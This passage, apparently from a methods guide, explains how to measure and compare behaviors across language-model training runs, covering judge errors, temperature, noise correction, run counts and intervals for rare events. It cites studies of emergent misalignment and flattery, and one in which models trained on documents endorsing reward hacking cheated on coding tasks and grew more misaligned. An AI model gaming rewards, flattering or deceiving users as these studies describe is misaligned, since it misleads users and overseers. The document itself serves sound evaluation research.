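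The correction also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by having Mistral Large mark answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's, a difference that could be due to chance. On biology questions, J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them, the less accurate model could come out ahead with high confidence.

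Runs that differ only in seed are much more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so J will probably vary less between them. But a seed can change a model's style, and subtle flattery is harder to spot than blatant flattery. Suppose two runs both flatter users in 20% of responses, but the judge catches 80% of one run's flattery and 70% of the other's. With a specificity of 0.95, the judge reports rates of 20% and 18%, even though the true rates are equal. The safest approach is to check some labels from every run. If that is too much work, the experimenter can check the runs with the highest and lowest observed rates, where a mistake would affect the spread most.

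These checks need to use the same unit as the score. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions in multi-turn conversations. The judge caught about a fifth of the kinds of defect that human reviewers found. According to the paper, using that fifth as the judge's sensitivity gives only a rough correction, because the formula needs the share of individual faulty turns that the judge caught. In one batch, no correction was possible because the judge flagged nothing, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A comparison of runs can go wrong in the same way if the score counts flattering responses but the check measures how often the judge recognizes flattering conversations.

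### Graded scores for dispositions

For a capability, the obvious graded score is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A disposition has no correct answer, but an experimenter can again use paired replies, one that shows the disposition and one that doesn't, and measure the probability that the model assigns to each.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used such a score in October 2026. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. For each prompt x, they had a misaligned and an aligned response. They scored a response y of |y| tokens by its average log-probability per token,

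q(y | x) = (1/|y|) × Σ log P(next token | x and the tokens so far),

and took the margin q(misaligned) − q(aligned). A positive margin means that the model finds the misaligned response more likely, token for token. The average keeps long responses from scoring worse just because they contain more tokens.

This score needs no judge once the responses exist, and no sampling. It can also detect a change in a model that still behaves well, because the margin can move from strongly to slightly negative before the model ever misbehaves. However, it doesn't measure what the model would write. The two measures gave these results on the same nine prompts:

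| Fine-tuned on | Average margin | Misaligned responses when the model wrote its own |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | −0.009 | 38.9% |
| Financial advice | 0.013 | 50.7% |
| Extreme sports | −0.022 | 41.7% |

The financial model ranks first on both measures, but the other two models swap places. That swap could be chance, since it amounts to four responses out of 144. The larger problem is that the margins cannot be converted into rates, because a margin covers only one of the many ways a model can express a bad attitude. On a prompt where both responses are 100 tokens long, a margin of −0.022 per token makes the aligned response nine times as likely as the misaligned one, yet the sports model misbehaved in over 40% of its own responses. Margins also varied widely between prompts even though the averages were near zero, with the medical model's ranging from −0.33 to 0.62.

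The source of the fixed responses also matters. Haseeb and Tahir took all of theirs from the medical model, which they acknowledge may favor that model's way of writing. In a comparison of training runs, the responses should come from people or from a model outside the experiment. Several pairs per prompt are better than one. The experimenter should also let every run answer some prompts freely, to check whether runs with higher margins misbehave more. The matching capability score is the margin between a correct solution and a plausible wrong one of similar length, and the experimenter should check it in the same way against solutions the runs write themselves.

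Another way to get a graded score is to have a judge rate each response, for example from 0 to 100. Many studies collect such ratings but then apply a cutoff, which loses the detail. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, tested how much the cutoff matters. They fine-tuned four small models on answers that were appropriate in context, such as advice on selecting farm animals by sex, and found that the models applied similar reasoning to people. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned responses rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

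Bakman and colleagues counted a response as misaligned if the judge rated it 70 or higher. When they varied this cutoff from 50 to 90, the rates changed, but the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning stayed the same for all four models and all three topics. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on the cutoff. But changing the cutoff can greatly alter the spread between runs without changing the direction of a large effect, as in the flattery example. Bakman and colleagues trained with three seeds and reported the average, so their results don't show how the spread depends on the cutoff. Anyone with ratings from several seeds could work this out without training another model.

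Adding a second cutoff can make a score depend on a second behavior. Haseeb and Tahir counted a response as misaligned only if the judge also rated it at least 70 out of 100 for coherence, so a run that gives more incoherent responses will have a lower misalignment rate even if its attitudes are no better. Reporting the share of coherent responses separately would show this, just as reporting the attempt rate shows refusals on an exam.

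### Answer format and temperature

MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. Madaan and colleagues also tried a cloze version, which leaves out the list and checks which answer text the model rates as the most likely continuation. Averaged over training, the standard deviation across their ten seeds was 0.57 points with letters and 0.22 points with cloze. Average accuracy at the end of training was 25.9% with letters and 37.5% with cloze, so the models had some of the knowledge but couldn't yet express it as a letter.

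The better format depends on the model. Llama 3 70B, a much stronger model, scored 78.7% with letters and 60.6% in the cloze version. A format that was steadier for a small model may not be steadier for a large one.

Answer format can also cause most of the difference in scores between runs. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the copies that never learned the multiple-choice format scored near 0% on MMLU, although guessing letters would have earned about 25%. Likewise, a tester who looks for the letter of the cautious option may record a lack of caution when a run replies in a full sentence. The capability and disposition tests should use the same format, either letters or free responses, and the experimenter should count invalid answers separately.

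The last setting to match is temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature T, the software raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

Suppose a model refuses if its response begins with "Sorry" and complies if it begins with "Sure." One run gives "Sorry" a probability of 45% and another gives it 55%. At a temperature of 1, the runs refuse 45% and 55% of the time. At 0.5, the rates are 40% and 60%, and at 0 they are 0% and 100%. A temperature of 0 is therefore another threshold. It exaggerates differences between runs on prompts where the probability of refusal is close to 50% and hides them on other prompts.

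Temperature affects long answers differently from short ones. Suppose a calculation takes 200 tokens and the model gives the right token a 99.8% probability at every step. At a temperature of 0 it always succeeds, but at 1 it succeeds only 67% of the time, because one wrong token ruins the result. If the chance of a wrong token differed slightly between runs, accuracy would change at 1 but not at 0.

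Many comparisons mix these settings unintentionally. Haseeb and Tahir sampled their models' responses at a temperature of 1, which is a reasonable way to measure a disposition, while Madaan and colleagues computed MMLU scores without sampling, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. Combining two such results would compare a disposition measured with random word choice to a capability measured without it. Using one temperature for both tests removes that mismatch, but the same temperature can still affect a one-word decision and a long calculation very differently. It is therefore worth running both tests at a temperature of 0 and again at the temperature users will get, and treating the comparison as unsettled if which behavior is more sensitive depends on the temperature.

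## Separating differences between runs from measurement noise

Matching the scoring does not make two tests equally noisy, because one may use far more responses than the other. If the measurement errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances add:

V = σ² + N.

Here V is the variance of the observed scores across runs, σ² is the between-run variance (the square of the between-run spread), and N is the noise variance.

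Suppose two behaviors each occur in 20% of responses on average, and each has a between-run spread of 3 points. An experimenter measures one on 1,000 responses per run and the other on only 100. If every response is an independent draw at rate p, the noise variance for n responses is p(1 − p)/n. In squared percentage points, this gives:

| | 1,000 responses | 100 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Between-run variance, σ² | 9 | 9 |
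| Noise variance, N | 1.6 | 16 |
| Observed variance, V | 10.6 | 25 |
| Observed standard deviation | 3.3 points | 5.0 points |

The two behaviors are equally sensitive, but the one with the shorter test looks about one and a half times as sensitive as the other. Subtracting N from V leaves 9 in both columns, which removes the apparent difference.

V is estimated from data, so it can be smaller than N by chance, which makes the estimate of σ² negative. Reporting zero is reasonable for a single behavior, but an experimenter who averages over many behaviors should keep the negative values. Replacing them with zeros would raise the average, most of all for the behaviors with the noisiest tests.

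### Estimating the noise from individual prompts

The formula p(1 − p)/n usually overstates the noise when all runs answer the same prompts, because some prompts get the same result from almost every run. Suppose a test has 100 prompts. Ten always elicit flattery, 70 never do, and each run has a 50% chance of flattering on each of the other 20. The average rate is 20%, so the formula gives a noise variance of 16 squared percentage points. But only the 20 uncertain prompts add noise, and their contribution is 20 × 0.25/100², or 5 squared points. If the observed standard deviation across runs is 4 points, the observed variance is 16 squared points, all of which would be noise according to the formula. Subtracting the prompt-by-prompt estimate instead leaves 11 squared points, which is a between-run standard deviation of about 3.3 points.

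Jordan, whose image networks varied more on sketches than on photographs, derived an estimator that makes this correction from the test results. It works because real differences between runs show up across many prompts. If some runs really flatter more, the runs that flatter on one prompt will, on average, also flatter more often on another. If all runs have the same true score, whether a run flatters on one prompt does not, on average, predict whether it flatters on another.

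Let yᵢ be a run's result on prompt i, for example 1 for flattery and 0 otherwise. The run's score is the average of n such results, and its variance across runs is

V = (1/n²) × [sum of Var(yᵢ) over all prompts + sum of Cov(yᵢ, yⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j].

Now pick two prompts at random. For any one run, the expected product of its deviations from the average run on those two prompts is the square of its deviation in true score, because the prompts are independent draws. Averaging over runs turns that square into the between-run variance. The expected covariance between two random prompts is therefore exactly σ². Since there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, on average

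V = (average prompt variance)/n + (1 − 1/n)σ².

Solving for σ² gives Jordan's estimator:

estimated σ² = n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) × sum of Var(yᵢ)].

The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over the random choice of test prompts. The proof puts almost no restriction on the kind of score, so the estimator also works for graded ratings. It also removes the noise from random word choice, because that randomness is independent from one response to the next, and one response per prompt is enough. With few runs, every variance in the formula should use the number of runs minus one as its divisor.

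The estimator can't remove an error that affects many prompts in the same run. If a judge mistakes one run's warm tone for flattery, that run's score will rise on many prompts, and the estimator will count the increase as a real difference between runs. Near-duplicate prompts cause a similar problem, because a run that happens to flatter on one version will probably flatter on the others.

Jordan applied the estimator to CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, after training 60,000 networks with different seeds at each of several training lengths. For the longest training, the best and worst networks differed by 1.4 percentage points on the test pictures, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points. Correction reduced the standard deviation to 0.033 points, a twentyfold drop in variance. In a simpler check, the quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test pictures were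 only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so choosing the "best" seed would have gained almost nothing. But after much shorter training, the correction barely changed the standard deviation (0.56 points before, 0.52 after), so those networks really did differ.

Correcting for noise can also widen a gap. Jordan fine-tuned a smaller and a larger version of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task that asks whether two sentences mean the same thing:

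| | Observed standard deviation | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 points | 0.21 points |
| BERT-large | 2.24 points | 2.08 points |

The larger model's scores varied across runs about three times as much as the smaller model's before correction for measurement noise, and ten times as much after it. The test was the same for both models, but noise made up most of the smaller model's spread and little of the larger model's. Noise therefore hides a difference in variation between two behaviors when their tests are equally noisy, and exaggerates it when one test is much shorter.

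For capabilities, an experimenter can sometimes predict the noise before training anything. Jordan proves that on tasks with two possible answers, the noise variance is about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate and n is the number of questions. The proof assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among questions where 30% of runs give a particular answer, that answer is correct 30% of the time. The formula closely fit 511 binary classification tasks made from CIFAR-10. With 1,000 questions and a 10% error rate, it predicts a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points, while p(1 − p)/n predicts 0.95. Dispositions have no correct answers to calibrate against, so the experimenter has to estimate their noise from pilot runs.

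### Correcting correlations

Noise makes spreads look too large, but it makes correlations look too small. An experimenter may want to know, for example, whether the runs that flatter most are also the worst at algebra. Charles Spearman, a psychologist, published the standard correction in 1904. It uses the reliability of each score, which is the share of observed variance that is real:

R = σ²/V.

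In the example with two behaviors at 20%, the reliability is 0.85 with 1,000 responses and 0.36 with 100. If the noise in the two scores is independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂).

If two scores have reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.36, a true correlation of 0.80 between them would appear as 0.80 × √(0.85 × 0.36), or about 0.44. Dividing the observed correlation by that square root recovers the true one. To estimate a score's reliability, the experimenter can test every run twice on separate sets of prompts and correlate the two sets of scores.

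This correction also affects the effective breadth of a score, which depends on how strongly its facets correlate across runs. Suppose the 50 subjects of an exam have an observed correlation of 0.1, and each subject's score has a reliability of 0.5. The true correlation is then 0.2, which lowers the effective breadth from 8.5 to 4.6. Without the correction, the experimenter would overestimate how much averaging over subjects reduces the variation in exam scores between runs.

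Spearman's formula goes wrong when two scores share their noise. If a judge labels the same responses for both flattery and dishonesty, one odd response can raise both scores, and the correction will inflate a correlation that is already partly noise. Very low reliabilities can also push the corrected correlation above 1. A true correlation can't be that high, so such a result usually means that the test was too short or there were too few runs.

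### Three runs of a small Turkish model

*ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) describes building a Turkish chat model with 151 million parameters. One check measures whether the model still knows the user's name after a long story or confuses it with a character's. This mostly tests a capability, since the model has no reason to get the name wrong deliberately. Three models trained on identical data with different seeds failed 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials.

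To see whether chance in the test could explain this, suppose all three models have the same true failure rate. The best estimate is 30 failures in 150 trials, or 20%, so each model should fail about ten times. The standard deviation of such a count is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or 2.8. The lowest and highest counts are 7 below and 8 above the expected ten. A chi-square test adds up the squared deviations and divides by the variance:

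(7² + 1² + 8²)/8 = 14.25.

With three models, chance alone would produce a value this large about once in 1,250 experiments. The observed standard deviation is 15.1 percentage points and the noise is 5.7, which leaves a between-run spread of about 14 points.

The calculation assumes 50 independent trials. If they were really ten stories with five attempts each, a model that confused the names in one attempt at a story would probably do so again in the others, and the test would contain less information than 50 independent trials. At worst, all five attempts at each story would always agree, and the chi-square value would fall to 14.25/5, or 2.85. Chance alone produces a value at least that large about a quarter of the time. An experimenter who repeats prompts should calculate one average per prompt and treat the prompts, not the responses, as observations.

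With a longer test, a given difference between runs is less likely to be noise. Teke later tested three seeds of a different recipe on 200 trials each, and they failed 46, 30 and 59 times. The standard deviation of the failure rates is 7.3 percentage points, and measurement noise is about 3.0 points. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a between-run standard deviation of 6.6 points.

The three models from the first recipe can also be compared on something closer to a disposition, how often they deflected questions instead of answering them. They did so in 4.2%, 8.8% and 9.1% of responses, a standard deviation of 2.7 points. The released model's rate came from 118 responses. If all three tests were that size, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 2.4 points, so the models may not differ in deflection. The capability clearly varied between these runs while the disposition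 may not have, but three runs and one pair of behaviors are weak evidence about the general claim.

### Dividing the variance among its sources

A crossed design can show how much of the remaining spread comes from the seed and how much from the data. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, used one with a 35-billion-parameter agent that operates websites. They fine-tuned the agent to fix mistakes such as continuing to click after it had placed an order. For each of three mistakes, they collected three independent batches of training data and trained on each batch with the same eight seeds. The score was the share of new test screens on which the agent took the right action.

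| Mistake | Average score | Spread from data batch | Spread from seed | Unexplained spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping after an order | 79% | 10 points | 7 points | 18 points |
| Leaving a required field empty | 72% | 10 points | 6.5 points | 13 points |
| Not clicking a search filter | 29% | 26 points | 12 points | 22 points |

The seed explained at most 10% of the variance for any mistake. For the search filter, the hardest mistake to fix, the data batch explained 48%, and some runs barely learned the fix.

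The seed column shows only whether a particular seed, say seed 5, does well with every batch of data, so a low figure there doesn't mean that new seeds hardly matter. There is little reason to expect a seed to do consistently well, because the same random numbers put different examples in a different order. If seed 5 does well with one batch and badly with another, the difference goes into the unexplained column, along with any variation that remains between runs with identical seeds. Sahu and Pandey retrained one configuration of the search-filter fix without changing anything, and its score went from 5% to 86%.

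The seed and unexplained variances both contribute to how much two runs on the same data differ. Adding them gives spreads of about 19, 15 and 25 points for the three mistakes. These spreads are larger than the data batch's contribution for the two easier mistakes and about the same for the search filter.

Sahu and Pandey also found that drawing data subsets from a single batch can hide instability. When they did this for the search-filter fix, the standard deviation was 18 points and none of 24 runs failed outright. With independently collected batches, the standard deviation was 36 points and three of ten runs scored below 10%. An experimenter who uses data subsets as the perturbation should therefore say whether they come from one collection or several.

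Testing the same agent again gave the same score, so random responses added no noise. The choice of test screens still could, because the tests had only 9 to 34 of them. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, separated these two kinds of noise in much smaller agents. The agents had to find a red ball in a grid world called XLand-MiniGrid. Reveron-Fonseca trained two designs with 30 seeds each, an LSTM (a network with memory) and an MLP (a network without it), and replayed each finished agent three times on the same 64 maps. The model for a single result is

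result = average + seed effect + map effect + (seed × map) effect + noise.

The map effect is how hard a map is for all agents, so it cancels when comparing agents on the same maps. The seed × map effect captures how a map suits some agents more than others. The noise is the variation in results when the same agent replays the same map.

For the MLP, the seed variance was 0.0032 per episode, the seed × map variance was 0.0184 and the noise variance was 0.1313. Averaging over 64 maps divides the last two by 64, so the three components contribute 0.0032, 0.0003 and 0.0021 to the variance between scores. Noise accounted for 37% of the total. For the LSTM, whose runs differed more, noise accounted for 16%.

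These shares depend on the score as well as on the agents. Reveron-Fonseca also recorded whether each agent had "acquired" the task, meaning it passed a threshold, normally 75% success, at two checks in a row during training. For this yes-or-no score, the noise share was 76%, and replaying the same saved networks changed the result for 8 of the 30 LSTM runs. If a team used such a score for a disposition and average success for a capability, it would mostly be comparing noise in the disposition score with real variation in the capability score.

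The shares also show whether to spend money on testing each agent more or on training more agents. When the measure was the final success rate, detecting a 10-point difference between the two designs took an estimated 11 seeds per design. Replaying each agent three times reduced this only to 9, because most of the variation was between agents. When the measure was the verdict, the same three replays reduced the number from 93 seeds to 46.

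### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Although thousands of responses from one model provide a lot of evidence about that model, they provide very little about what another training run would produce. An analysis that treats the responses as independent evidence about a training method will therefore give error bars that are too narrow.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) used RL to train a model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation, and measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its written reasoning. They repeated the training with three seeds and got values of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant when tested across conversations (p = 0.02, 0.0015 and 0.00000025), but the second had the opposite sign from the others, so a researcher with only one of these runs could have published a confident result in either direction.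 When each run is treated as one observation, the average is 0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.20 to 0.26.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reanalyzed their own experiment for this reason. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on documents describing reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to earn reward) as acceptable, then trained it with RL on programming tasks that it could cheat on. They had hoped the documents would keep cheating from spreading into broader misalignment, but models trained on them became more misaligned than models that were not. They calculated the error bars in their main chart by pooling test results from all the runs in each group. In an appendix, they reduced each run to a single score and compared the groups again.

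The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. A permutation test measures how often a random division of the nine scores would produce a difference in averages at least this large. Nine runs can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and only the actual division produces a difference this large. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008, which is the smallest possible with so few runs, however many test prompts are used.

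Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways. The most extreme division has a mirror image with the groups swapped, so a two-sided permutation test can never give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10. Studies with three seeds per group can therefore reach the usual 5% threshold only by assuming a shape for the distribution, typically a bell curve.

### How many runs a comparison needs

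The claim about training compares how much scores vary between runs, and estimating that spread takes more runs than estimating an average. The three Greek-reasoning fine-tunes in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The uncertainty in a ratio of two spreads comes from both spreads. If the scores are normally distributed, the F distribution gives the factor by which the true ratio could plausibly lie above or below the observed one. The last column applies that factor to an experiment in which the disposition varied twice as much as the capability.

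| Runs per side | 95% factor | Plausible true ratio if the observed ratio is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2 | 0.3 to 12 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.6 to 6.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.3 to 3.2 |

With five runs per side, an experimenter can't distinguish a disposition that is twice as sensitive as the capability from one that is less sensitive. Detecting a true ratio of 2 with 80% probability takes nearly 20 runs per side, and detecting a ratio of 1.5 takes about 50. Lu and colleagues found a fourteenfold gap between refusal and arithmetic with three seeds. That gap probably isn't due only to chance in which runs were sampled, although measurement noise may explain part of it. Their twofold gap on the other puzzle could easily be due to chance.

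The factors in the table leave out measurement noise. Subtracting the noise removes its bias but not the uncertainty it causes. With k runs, the standard error of the estimated between-run variance, as a share of the true value, is roughly

√(2/(k − 1)) × V/σ².

In the example with two behaviors at 20%, ten runs give a standard error of 56% for the behavior with 1,000 responses and 131% for the one with 100. The shorter test would need about 51 runs instead of ten to match the longer test's precision, and extra responses are nearly always cheaper than 41 more training runs. But more responses help little once the measurement noise is small. Even an unlimited number would only reduce the 56% to 47%.

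Detecting a change in the average requires a different calculation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates the number of runs needed in each group as

2 × [(1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ]²,

where Δ is the difference to detect, for a test at the 5% level with a 90% chance of success. With a between-run spread of 4.4 points, a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per group and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. An experimenter who wants to know whether a small fine-tune made a model less honest needs this formula. One who wants to know whether honesty varies more than algebra needs the table.

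### Comparing two behaviors on the same runs

Scores for two behaviors measured on the same checkpoints are not independent. The Pitman-Morgan test (1939) compares two variances while accounting for this dependence. *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (Arratia, Cabaña and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare the prediction errors of two models on the same data, and the same algebra applies to two behaviors measured on the same runs.

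Let X be a run's disposition score and Y its capability score, both on a common scale. For each run, calculate the sum X + Y and the difference X − Y. Then

Cov(X + Y, X − Y) = Var(X) − Var(Y),

because the two cross terms cancel. The variances are equal exactly when the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. If X varies more, it dominates both the sum and the difference, so they tend to rise and fall together. The test is therefore an ordinary test of a correlation r across k runs:

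t = r × √((k − 2)/(1 − r²)),

which follows a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom if the scores have a bell-shaped distribution.

Suppose ten runs have a standard deviation of 4 on honesty and 2 on algebra. If the two scores are uncorrelated, r = (16 − 4)/(16 + 4) = 0.6 and t = 2.1, which gives p ≈ 0.07. If their correlation is 0.7, then r = 0.72 and t = 3.0, which gives p ≈ 0.02. Scoring both behaviors on the same checkpoints therefore makes the comparison fairer and also makes the gap easier to detect, because the two scores share some of their variation.

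The statistical test compares observed variances, so a behavior measured with more noise will look more sensitive. The experimenter should therefore equalize the noise variances before using it. One way is to use only a random subset of responses from the more precise measurement. This discards data, but subtracting the noise variance from each observed variance instead would break the test's simple link to a correlation. An experimenter who prefers subtraction can resample whole runs, keeping each run's two scores together, and recalculate the difference in corrected variances each time. With only five or ten runs, the resulting intervals tend to be too narrow.

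Arratia and colleagues warn of another weakness: the standard test performs poorly when the data contain more extreme values than a bell curve would. They recommend fitting a straight line that predicts the difference from the sum, then testing whether its slope is zero, using a standard error that allows for uneven scatter (the HC4 correction). This makes the test more robust, but no standard error can fix a comparison in which one failed run accounts for most of the variance.

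### When runs split into two groups

A few runs can be too few to establish whether scores fall into two groups. For the search-filter fix, scores across ten runs clustered around 9% and 80%, with about 40% of the runs in the lower group. Sahu and Pandey used a dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak. It gave p = 0.38 with five runs and p = 0.07 with ten, so even ten runs fell just short of the usual 0.05 threshold. A separate comparison of statistical models favored two groups over one.

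Small experiments can easily miss the lower group. If 30% of runs fail, every run will succeed in 34% of three-run experiments, 17% of five-run experiments and 3% of ten-run experiments. The three runs of the Greek fine-tunes may have included a failure, but three scores are too few to tell a separate group from an ordinary bad run.

A standard deviation describes such results poorly. If a share w of the runs belongs to the lower group and the group averages are a distance D apart, then

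variance = w(1 − w)D² + average variance within the groups.

With w = 0.4 and D = 71 points, the first term alone gives a standard deviation of 35 points. If only 10% of the runs failed, it would give 21 points with the same gap between the groups. Two behaviors could therefore have the same standard deviation even if one fails mildly in many runs and the other fails badly in a few.

Sahu and Pandey reported the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the runs, which was 56% with a 95% interval from 19% to 81%. This reduces the influence of extreme runs, but here the result is a score that hardly any run had. Alongside a plot of every run, it is more informative to report the share in each group, with an interval, and each group's average and internal spread. The intervals will be wide. Four failures in ten runs, for example, are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere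 from 12% to 74%. (Very rare failures need intervals of their own.)

The experimenter should also check whether the same runs fail on both behaviors. The low-scoring Greek run was also the one that most often left out the required answer line, so one accident lowered both its accuracy and its compliance with instructions. A run that breaks down on everything is evidence that training is unstable, not that dispositions are especially sensitive. The experimenter should decide before training what counts as a failed run, then report the comparison with and without such runs. An experimenter who excluded runs after seeing the scores could make whichever behavior they expected to be stable look stable.

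## Sample sizes and error bars for rare behaviors

Many dispositions that worry safety researchers appear in fewer than 1% of responses. At such rates, measurement noise is small in percentage points but large relative to the rate. If a model deceives users in 1% of responses, the rate measured from 1,000 independent responses has a standard deviation of √(0.01 × 0.99/1,000), or 0.31 percentage points, which is nearly a third of the true rate. Ten identical copies of the model would typically score between about 0.5% and 1.5%, so the worst copy would look about three times as deceptive as the best. The same test has more noise at a true rate of 50% (1.6 points), but that is only about 3% of the rate.

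Precision depends mostly on how many events the test catches. To estimate a rate p to within a fraction e of its own size, with 95% confidence, a tester needs about

n = 1.96² × (1 − p)/(e² × p)

independent responses. McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, tabulate the results. A margin of 20% takes about 860 responses at a rate of 10%, 9,500 at 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. In each case, the test would catch 86 to 96 events.

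They recommend a margin of error between 10% and 50% of the rate, rather than a fixed number of percentage points. In their example, a tester who doesn't know the rate and plans for a margin of 4 percentage points needs about 600 responses. If the true rate is 0.1%, there are no events in more than half of such tests, so the usual 95% interval contains the true rate only 45% of the time.

### What a test with no events can show

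The usual 95% interval is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of responses. If the behavior never appears in the sample, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, which implies that the behavior never happens. Student's interval, which is wider for small samples, has the same problem because its margin is a multiple of the sample standard deviation, which is also zero. So does the bootstrap, because it resamples the observed responses, none of which contains the behavior.

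It is better to ask which true rates could plausibly have produced the result. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − p) = −3.0. Since log(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, the highest plausible rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A team that sees no deception in 1,000 responses can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 deceptive responses per million.

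Wilson's interval extends this idea to any count. It keeps every rate p for which the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations, using the standard deviation that p itself implies. Solving for p gives

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The exact interval, also known as Clopper-Pearson, works directly with binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower has a 2.5% chance, and its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher has a 2.5% chance. With 1,000 responses, the three methods give these 95% intervals:

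| Events | Usual interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 1 | −0.10% to 0.30% | 0.02% to 0.56% | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10 | 0.38% to 1.62% | 0.54% to 1.83% | 0.48% to 1.83% |

With zero events, the upper limit of the exact interval is 3.7/n, rather than the 3/n given by the rule of three, because the exact interval leaves 2.5% in each tail while the rule of three puts all 5% in one.

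*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared such methods on 80,000 simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and the bootstrap also fell short. Wilson's interval and a simple Bayesian one came close to the intended 95%, so the paper recommends both. The exact interval is safe but tends to be wider than necessary. McGrath and Burke add that the choice of method matters much less once the sample is large enough for a reasonable relative margin.

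The rule of three gives an upper limit on the rate of an unobserved event, not an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. Similarly, if a team comparing training runs replaces zero events in 1,000 with 0.3%, that run will look worse than one with a single event in 1,000, whose observed rate is 0.1%.

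Zero events in one run can still be evidence of a difference. Suppose one run produces no deceptive responses in 1,000 and another produces 8 in 1,000. The ratio of the rates is infinite, and *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* notes that researchers often wrongly conclude from such a result that the sample was too small. If the two runs had the same underlying rate, each of the eight events would be equally likely to come from either run, so the chance of all eight coming from the same run would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%.

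None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judge. If the true rate of deception is 0.1%, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses produces about ten false alarms for every real case, and a small change in a run's style could shift the false-alarm rate by more than the deception rate itself. The judge would flag about 1,000 of 96,000 responses, few enough for people to recheck them all, along with a sample of the rest.

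### Why many responses from a few prompts count for less

A team short of prompts may try to reach 96,000 responses by asking the same questions again and again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains why this soon stops helping. If a test takes m responses to each of k randomly chosen prompts, the variance of its score is

[variance of the prompts' own rates + (average variance within a prompt)/m]/k.

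Increasing m, the number of responses per prompt, shrinks only the second term, which comes from variance within prompts. Suppose that 2% of all possible prompts elicit deception half the time and the others never do, so the average rate is 1%. The variance between prompts is then 0.0049, and the average variance within a prompt is 0.005. With one response to each of 10,000 different prompts, the standard error is 0.10 percentage points. With 100 responses to each of 100 prompts, it is 0.70 percentage points, about the same as with one response to each of 200 prompts.

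In 13% of such tests, none of the 100 prompts would be able to elicit deception. The team would see no deception in 10,000 responses, and the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.03%, even though the true rate is 1%. The team has to apply the rule to the number of prompts instead, which gives an upper limit of 3% on the share of prompts that elicit deception.

When some events do occur, Miller's clustering correction estimates the right standard error from the data:

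(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here s is the score of one response, s̄ is the average score, n is the total number of responses, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different responses to the same prompt. If responses to the same prompt are unrelated, the positive and negative products in the sum roughly cancel. If they are always identical, the correction makes each prompt count as a single observation.

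Miller tried this correction on reading tests, where several questions share a passage. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was only as informative as about 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was 1.10. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies the same correction to repeated responses to one prompt.

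When two runs answer the same prompts, the team should calculate the difference between them on each prompt and apply the correction to those differences.

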